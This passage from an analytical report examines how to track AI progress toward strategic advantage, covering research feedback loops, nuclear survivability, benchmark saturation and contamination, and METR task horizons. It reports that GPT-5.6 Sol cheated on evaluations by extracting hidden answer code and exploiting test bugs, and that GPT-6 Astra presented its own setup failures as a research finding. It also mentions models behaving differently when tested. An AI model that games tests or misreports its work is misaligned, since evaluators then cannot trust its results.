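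The estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above 1. The case above averages results from three areas of AI research, whose central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For two of them, the 90% intervals include values below 1. Tadepalli cites another estimate, 0.83, from computer chess. All of these estimates come from years when companies were also adding chips rapidly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this may have made software research look more productive than it was.

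Tadepalli argues that one ratio isn't enough because AI must improve in two ways. It must get cheaper to run, which provides more automated researchers, and it must learn to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the rest. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The efficiency of leading models accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined.

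Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how close recursive self-improvement is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly calculate that, for it to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, or about 9% per point over the previous 16 points, though the true figure was probably lower. But Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising, and METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

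The main argument against an intelligence explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more research labour can make up for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually blocks the feedback from better AI to faster research, unless ideas get easier to find as research advances.

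Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so the loop could continue. In their second, they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and the elasticity was about zero, which would stop the loop. The data are too limited to show which model is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

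The time each trip round the loop takes also limits growth. Ord shows that if this time is fixed, growth can be very fast but cannot become infinite in a finite time, though some economic models predict that it will. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

AI progress might also accelerate in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at software and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, while improving slowly at messier work. This might barely change economic growth but could still matter a great deal for cyberweapons.

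### Finding every nuclear launcher

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Suppose it has ten launchers, and an attacker finds each one with probability 0.9 and destroys every launcher it finds. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the probability of finding each launcher rises to 0.99, that chance falls to about 10%. The arithmetic is the same as for a long task, because a disarming strike has to succeed against every launcher, just as a long task has to succeed at every step.

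The defender can respond by adding launchers, but at a success rate of 0.99, it would need about 105 to restore the original 65%. Building that many would take years, so an attacker whose sensors improved faster might have a temporary advantage.

This simple model leaves out much that would help the defender. The attacker may find a launcher but fail to destroy it. If the attacker finds each launcher with probability 0.99 but destroys only 95% of those it finds, the chance that at least one of the ten survives is about 46%. The searches also may not be independent. If a single detection method finds either all ten launchers or none, and succeeds 90% of the time, the defender has a 10% chance of keeping its entire force and otherwise loses all of it.

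The attacker also has to trust its own estimate of the success rate, and as Fearon argued, it cannot rehearse the strike realistically. If it believes the rate is 0.99 when it is really 0.9, it is taking a 65% risk of retaliation. Even a true 10% risk of losing a city might deter most leaders, so how sharp this threshold is depends on how much risk a leader will accept, as well as on the sensors.

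Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AI will bring any state close to this point. He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. In conventional war, he expects chance and countermeasures to limit the advantage. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded. Better intelligence can pick the best gamble, but that gamble can still fail. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and netting. AI also cannot reliably reach computers disconnected from all networks. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States won on the battlefield but could not impose the governments it wanted.

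These are good reasons to doubt that an advantage in intelligence turns directly into control over rivals. But Weisiger gives no figures for how many weapons would survive, and better sensors and analysis might change the balance between hiding weapons and finding them. His points about countermeasures are stronger for a long war, where the defender has time to adapt, than for a single surprise attack.

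In the deliberately polemical essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) argues that AI cannot automate the judgement at the centre of military decisions because it has no goals or values of its own and no stake in the result. Even if he is right, a government could itself supply the goals and judgement and use AI only to search for submarines.

### Which thresholds could observers see coming?

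Reliability is the easiest to track. Anyone with access to a model can measure how its errors change with the length of a task, long before it succeeds at the longest tasks. But an observer also has to know how many steps a dangerous operation involves and how much checking the operator will add. The observer also cannot test a model that its developer has not released.

The most useful measure of automation is the share of work that still needs people. A fall from 10% to 1% matters far more than a fall from 60% to 51%, although both are drops of nine percentage points. Companies can best measure this share, and they would also have to say which tasks remain, since one slow task can hold back everything else.

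The critical value of r for feedback in AI research is known, but its actual value is not. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much of that spending goes to running AI systems to do research. Better figures could show the feedback loop strengthening before it became self-sustaining, but they would not show whether experiments will become a bottleneck later.

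Nuclear survivability is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because states keep both their detection methods and their hiding places secret. A defender can get some warning by using its best AI to hunt for its own submarines and mobile launchers. If these searches become more successful, the defender has reason to worry even without evidence about its rival, but a lack of improvement doesn't rule out the rival having better AI or better sensors.

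## What do benchmarks stop showing when models reach the top score?

Once the best models reach the top score on a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer shows how much those models differ or how fast they are improving. Harder tests can restore this information, often after a delay. But benchmarks measure models' abilities, and the weapon-like and general-purpose hypotheses differ on how those abilities affect the balance of power.

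### Why scores near 100% carry little information

Two models that score 96% and 98% look almost equal, but the second makes half as many mistakes. A formula from educational testing shows how large the gap in ability could be:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The research group Epoch AI uses this formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

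Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for the WeirdML test. At that slope, a model needs about 1 extra index point to go from 50% to 52%, but about 9 to go from 96% to 98%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best score on the index rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, reaching 174 with Claude Fable 5.2. At that pace, the gain from 96% to 98% would represent more than five months of progress.

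Chance can easily hide such a small difference. If the two models take a test of 100 questions and make their mistakes independently, the weaker one will tie with or beat the stronger one about a quarter of the time. Under the formula, a question a model answers correctly 98% of the time also gives only about a thirteenth as much information about its capability as one it answers correctly half the time.

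The highest meaningful score on a benchmark is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and differences within that range could be noise.

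### How quickly models reach the ceiling

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Recent tests designed to be very hard have saturated this quickly or are on track to do so.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
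| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 13.4%, early 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | nearly two years |
| Remote Labor Index (paid freelance projects) | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 13 months |

The later score in the first row is for GPT-6 Astra, as Latent Space reported at the model's launch. The other two later scores are for Claude Fable 5.2 and come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The early score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from Lee, and the comparison is rough because tools such as web search can raise a score.

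SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark's ceiling can look like a slowdown in AI progress. It consists of 500 real software problems, with automated tests to check each solution. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. For instance, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

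That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model lacking that knowledge could score at most about 84%, only slightly above the record. An observer who took the slowdown as a sign that AI was levelling off would have been misled mostly by the test's flaws. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. By June, the best score on that test was already 80.3%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

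### Contamination and test conditions

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled release notes describing a parameter that the problem never mentioned but the automated tests required.

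Contamination may also have inflated a perfect score in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of that drop may have come from harder questions.

Test makers can keep some questions secret to check whether access to the others has raised a model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the secret set. It solved 25% of the secret problems and 11% of the others, which gives no sign that access helped.

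Scores also depend on the software around the model. According to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, but it scored 62.7% with the standard set-up. Both figures are valid, but the higher one may be closer to what a determined user could achieve, which matters more for a warning. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

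### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to remain useful after models reach the top score on any single test. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and a newer model has taken B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the models are, which helps establish how hard C is compared with A. With many overlaps like this, Epoch can jointly estimate every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope (how quickly scores rise with capability).

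Models have uneven strengths, which a single overall score can hide. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that when GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166, its results corresponded to 170 on mathematics tests and 164 on software engineering tests. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four kinds of ability instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI. A strategist who sees only an unremarkable average could miss a dangerous strength in one field. Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of its scores come from only a few tests.

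Scores are least certain at the top of the scale. Leading models have nearly perfect scores on the older tests, so their positions depend mostly on newer tests that they still often fail. Few models have taken the newer tests, which makes their difficulty harder to estimate, and critics have had little time to find mistakes in them. By late October 2026, Epoch had raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169, a change equal to about two months of recent progress.

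Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would therefore get no score from Epoch until harder tests were available.

### Tests closer to real work

Some newer tests measure whether AI can produce work that a client or employer would accept. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. In January 2026, one of the researchers told The Washington Post (2026) that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs". The best score at the time was 2.5%, from systems tested in October 2025, and by November 2026 it had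 risen to 41.3%.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. Each model got one attempt at each task, with about as much background as a new employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points on Epoch's marking scheme. However, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

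Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The trial therefore revealed a difference that the index did not show.

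But the result is less reassuring than it sounds because the tasks in the trial were ones that AI still failed. Epoch had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough. If a trial drops each task once AI masters it, the results could keep showing that AI meets the standard on none of the tasks left, even as people do less and less of the work.

The result also depends on how good an answer must be to pass. MIT Sloan describes a study in which expert workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI answers to text-based job tasks. They found the answers at least minimally sufficient, without edits, on roughly 50–75% of tasks. Minimally sufficient work might be useless to a research group but good enough for an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

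### Would any score differ between the two worlds?

No benchmark score by itself separates weapon-like from general-purpose AI, because it doesn't measure who else has the model, how quickly they can respond or whether their most important weapons would survive. Suppose a model can break into almost any computer network. If one state has it and its rivals don't know, that state might be able to disable their power grids. The same model, with the same score, might make networks safer if many companies and governments have it and use it to repair their own systems.

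Both camps also expect scores to rise. High scores are consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' worry about automated AI research. They are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags behind invention, if economic effects stay modest.

Low scores can be more informative than top scores, at least on skills that a decisive advantage would require. Suppose models have a 90% chance of mastering a hard test of AI research by a certain date if AI is weapon-like, and an 80% chance if it is general-purpose. If they succeed, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and an observer who initially gave weapon-like AI a 20% probability should raise it only to about 22%. If they fail, the ratio is 0.5, and the probability should fall to about 11%.

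Epoch's trial is somewhat reassuring, because a model that mistakes its own set-up error for a discovery is probably not ready to run AI research alone. But the trial covered only publicly released models, and a cyberattack requires different skills from designing a clear chart. As models master the relevant tests, observers also lose the reassurance that failures provided.

The speed of improvement may be better evidence than current scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, presents a method for detecting rapid acceleration, which could be a sign that AI is speeding up its own development. Such acceleration would favour the weapon-like hypothesis somewhat, since a short lead would then matter more, but it would not show whether rivals were accelerating too. Epoch acknowledges that it studied a simple case in which the pace of progress changes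 once, at a definite point, whereas a real acceleration might build gradually.

### Can harder tests arrive soon enough?

The main reply to worries about saturation is that researchers keep writing harder tests. On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which covers fields including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%, so the test has plenty of room to show improvement. Within a month, it had shown a difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which the Epoch index could not distinguish.

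Replacement benchmarks do not always arrive on time. SWE-bench Pro was already available when OpenAI abandoned the older version, but Humanity's Last Exam appeared only in early 2025, after leading models had bunched near the top of MMLU during 2024. GPT-6 Astra all but completed ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and in late November a commentator quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) declared that test dead and looked ahead to ARC-AGI-4. These gaps matter because AI is changing quickly. At the recent pace, a six-month gap would cover nearly 10 points on the Epoch index.

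Checking a new test also takes time. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in August 2024, but OpenAI did not publish its findings about the remaining flaws until 18 months later. In October 2026, Epoch reported on its attempts to review eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

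Writing tests far in advance would shorten the delay, but a test can also be too hard to be useful at first. If every model scores close to zero, the test is as poor at distinguishing them as when every model scores close to 100%. Test makers therefore need several levels of difficulty ready at once, including tasks that no current model can do. This is expensive when the tasks resemble real work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that SemiAnalysis needed 14 specialist partners to produce the 206 tasks in GDPx.

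## Can the length of tasks AI completes serve as an early warning?

The length of tasks that AI completes can help forecast when models will handle longer software projects, but nobody has established what length would give a developer or a state a decisive strategic advantage. The standard measure is the task horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR has published estimates since March 2025.

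Test makers can always write a longer task, but in practice this measure saturates too, whenever models master the longest ones METR has prepared.

### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. In announcing it, METR (2025) explained that AI agents often seemed to struggle with stringing many actions together more than with any single step, and that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The method has four steps:

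1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. A model attempts each task several times, with software tools. A program usually scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR checks for cheating.
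3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve's formula is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. If β is 0.6 instead, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

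A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take people about 12 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the AI may be much more reliable on some than on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

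### From minutes to a working week

In March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
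|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR expanded its set of test tasks, its estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated time for this length to double therefore depends partly on which tasks METR chooses. The larger set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of them.

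| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (measured May 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

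When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model "roughly on-trend", partly based on information from Anthropic. METR could not reliably place the strongest models on the chart until it introduced longer tasks in November. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete could more than triple in that time.

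METR also doesn't measure every important model. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and by mid-2026 METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a major update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as METR originally estimated. This is a little slower than the 89-day doubling time in the January table, but the tasks are different, so progress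 has not necessarily slowed.

The trend is hard to forecast even a year ahead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by year-end. A 40-hour working week falls between the two forecasts.

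Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's employees considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being worth using. Models seem to be improving at this task, but these grades are too broad to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

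METR (2026) saw a similar contrast when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

One reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those areas, and cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Measures that rely on automatic scoring may therefore overstate how fast AI is improving overall.

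### Extrapolating the trend

Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, and an observer wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. This 50-fold increase requires about 5.6 doublings (log₂(50)), which would take about 20 months at the current rate and 40 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
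|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10,000 hours (five working years) | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |

An error in measuring today's horizon would change the dates less than the choice of task length or doubling time. If the true horizon were 2.3 times longer or shorter than 40 hours, the dates would move by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the date for tasks that take a working year would be 20 months later. At the current rate, AI would reach tasks that take a working month about 21 months before it reached tasks that take five working years.

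The timing also depends on the required reliability. If time horizons at 80% reliability remain a quarter to a sixth as long as those at 50%, models would reach any given task length at 80% reliability seven to nine months after reaching it at 50%.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The human completion times used to estimate task length are a major source of error. In a 2026 review of its own statistics, METR calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models' horizons look too long. Correcting for this might shorten those horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

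*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the whole trend shifts up or down, but the doubling time stays the same.

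ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the slope. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, their faster times would make those tasks look too short, and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon was growing.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. The original curve was shallow to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve predicts more success on long ones. Among the reasonable alternatives METR tried, some reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some doubled their 80% horizons.

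A few tasks can also have a large effect on the estimated horizon. When METR excluded tasks whose details were public, the model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few AI research tasks where the model had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

Doublings in task length may also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain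 part of the rapid growth in their time horizons during that period but can't explain the growth since then.

### When models cheat

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a single estimate of its horizon. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of agent software.

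新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives horizons from 11.3 to 270 hours, with an overall interval of 5 to 11,400 hours. The result depends heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, since counting a cheating run as a success rather than a failure raises the horizon. The 11.3-hour and 270-hour estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 16 months of progress at the current pace.

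Cheating may be useful evidence for an observer worried about cyberweapons. Breaking into the test environment doesn't show that a model can finish the assigned task, but it does show some ability to find and exploit software flaws. A time horizon calculated by counting every such run as a failure leaves out this evidence.

### Horizons on real work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs are messier. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of relying on automatic tests. It likens the times it records for humans to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project could often finish sooner.

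Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best model in September 2026 should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The comparison is rough because Naam's 26.7 hours is not a direct METR measurement. Some workplace tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the model, such as missing information. If 15% are impossible and β is 1, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks, which cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. This fourfold reduction could account for part of the 133-fold gap, but not all of it.

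AI's short task horizons on real work are reassuring about the automation of AI research, but less so about narrow tasks with a clear test of success. Breaking into a computer system may be more like METR's tasks than an ordinary office job, because the attacker can tell when the attack has worked.

### What length of task would be decisive?

Different routes to a decisive strategic advantage would require different skills. A state might learn to track every enemy submarine through better sensors and data analysis, without any AI that could complete a year-long software project. An AI that could complete such a project might not help find submarines. The length of tasks AI can complete is more relevant to automating AI research, but even there the critical length is unknown.

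The length of task AI must be able to complete before it can carry out large projects could be much shorter than the projects themselves. Cotra points out that people usually divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces and share them among a team. If AI agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

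Eighty hours is only one doubling from a 40-hour working week, which would take 3.6 months at the current rate. But "consistently" implies more than 50% reliability. If 80% reliability were enough, the 50% horizon would have to reach about 320 to 480 hours, which would take 11 to 13 months.

This uncertainty makes it hard to decide when to act. Suppose again that a government needs 18 months' warning. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double five times while the government prepared, so it would have to start when the horizon was 1/32 of the critical length. If the critical length were 2,000 hours, it should start at about 62 hours, which AI would reach in just over two months. If the critical length were below 1,280 hours, it should already have started.

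### Would the trend look different in a weapon-like world?

Like rising benchmark scores, steady exponential growth in the task horizon fits both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio of the trend so far is close to 1. We also can't tell from the shape of the curve what comes next. METR found that an exponential fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. But the early part of a curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential, and small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where it will level off.

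A further acceleration would be more informative, particularly if the automation of AI research were causing it, but it would take time to confirm. If the doubling time halved from 3.6 months to 1.8, the horizon would quadruple in 3.6 months instead of doubling. It would then be only twice as long as the old trend predicted, and METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Analysts would probably need several models to be confident that the trend had changed. After those 3.6 months, a horizon that started at 40 hours would have reached 160 hours and, at the new rate, would reach 2,000 in less than seven more months.

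The previous acceleration also became clear only gradually. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for models since 2024, using a larger set of tasks.

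An acceleration may also show up late in public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at these models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clearer when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included models that Anthropic had not released.

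## How much can unreleased models hide from outside observers?

Anthropic is the best-documented case, and its unreleased models seem to have been only weeks of progress ahead of its released ones. But METR dates a sharp acceleration in Anthropic's progress to October 2025 and published that finding about thirteen months later, with most of its evidence still secret.

### Why developers hold models back

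Some delay is unavoidable because developers test a model before they release it. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release in September, so a working version existed at least two weeks before customers could use it (METR, 2026).

Fear of misuse can lengthen the delay before outsiders can test a model. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically and in large numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations.

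Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a stronger successor to Mythos 5, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be keeping it back because it is specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors speed up.

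Cost is another reason not to release a model, since a company short of computing power may prefer to keep its most expensive model for its own use. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how buying extra capacity at short notice turned a quarterly profit into a loss.

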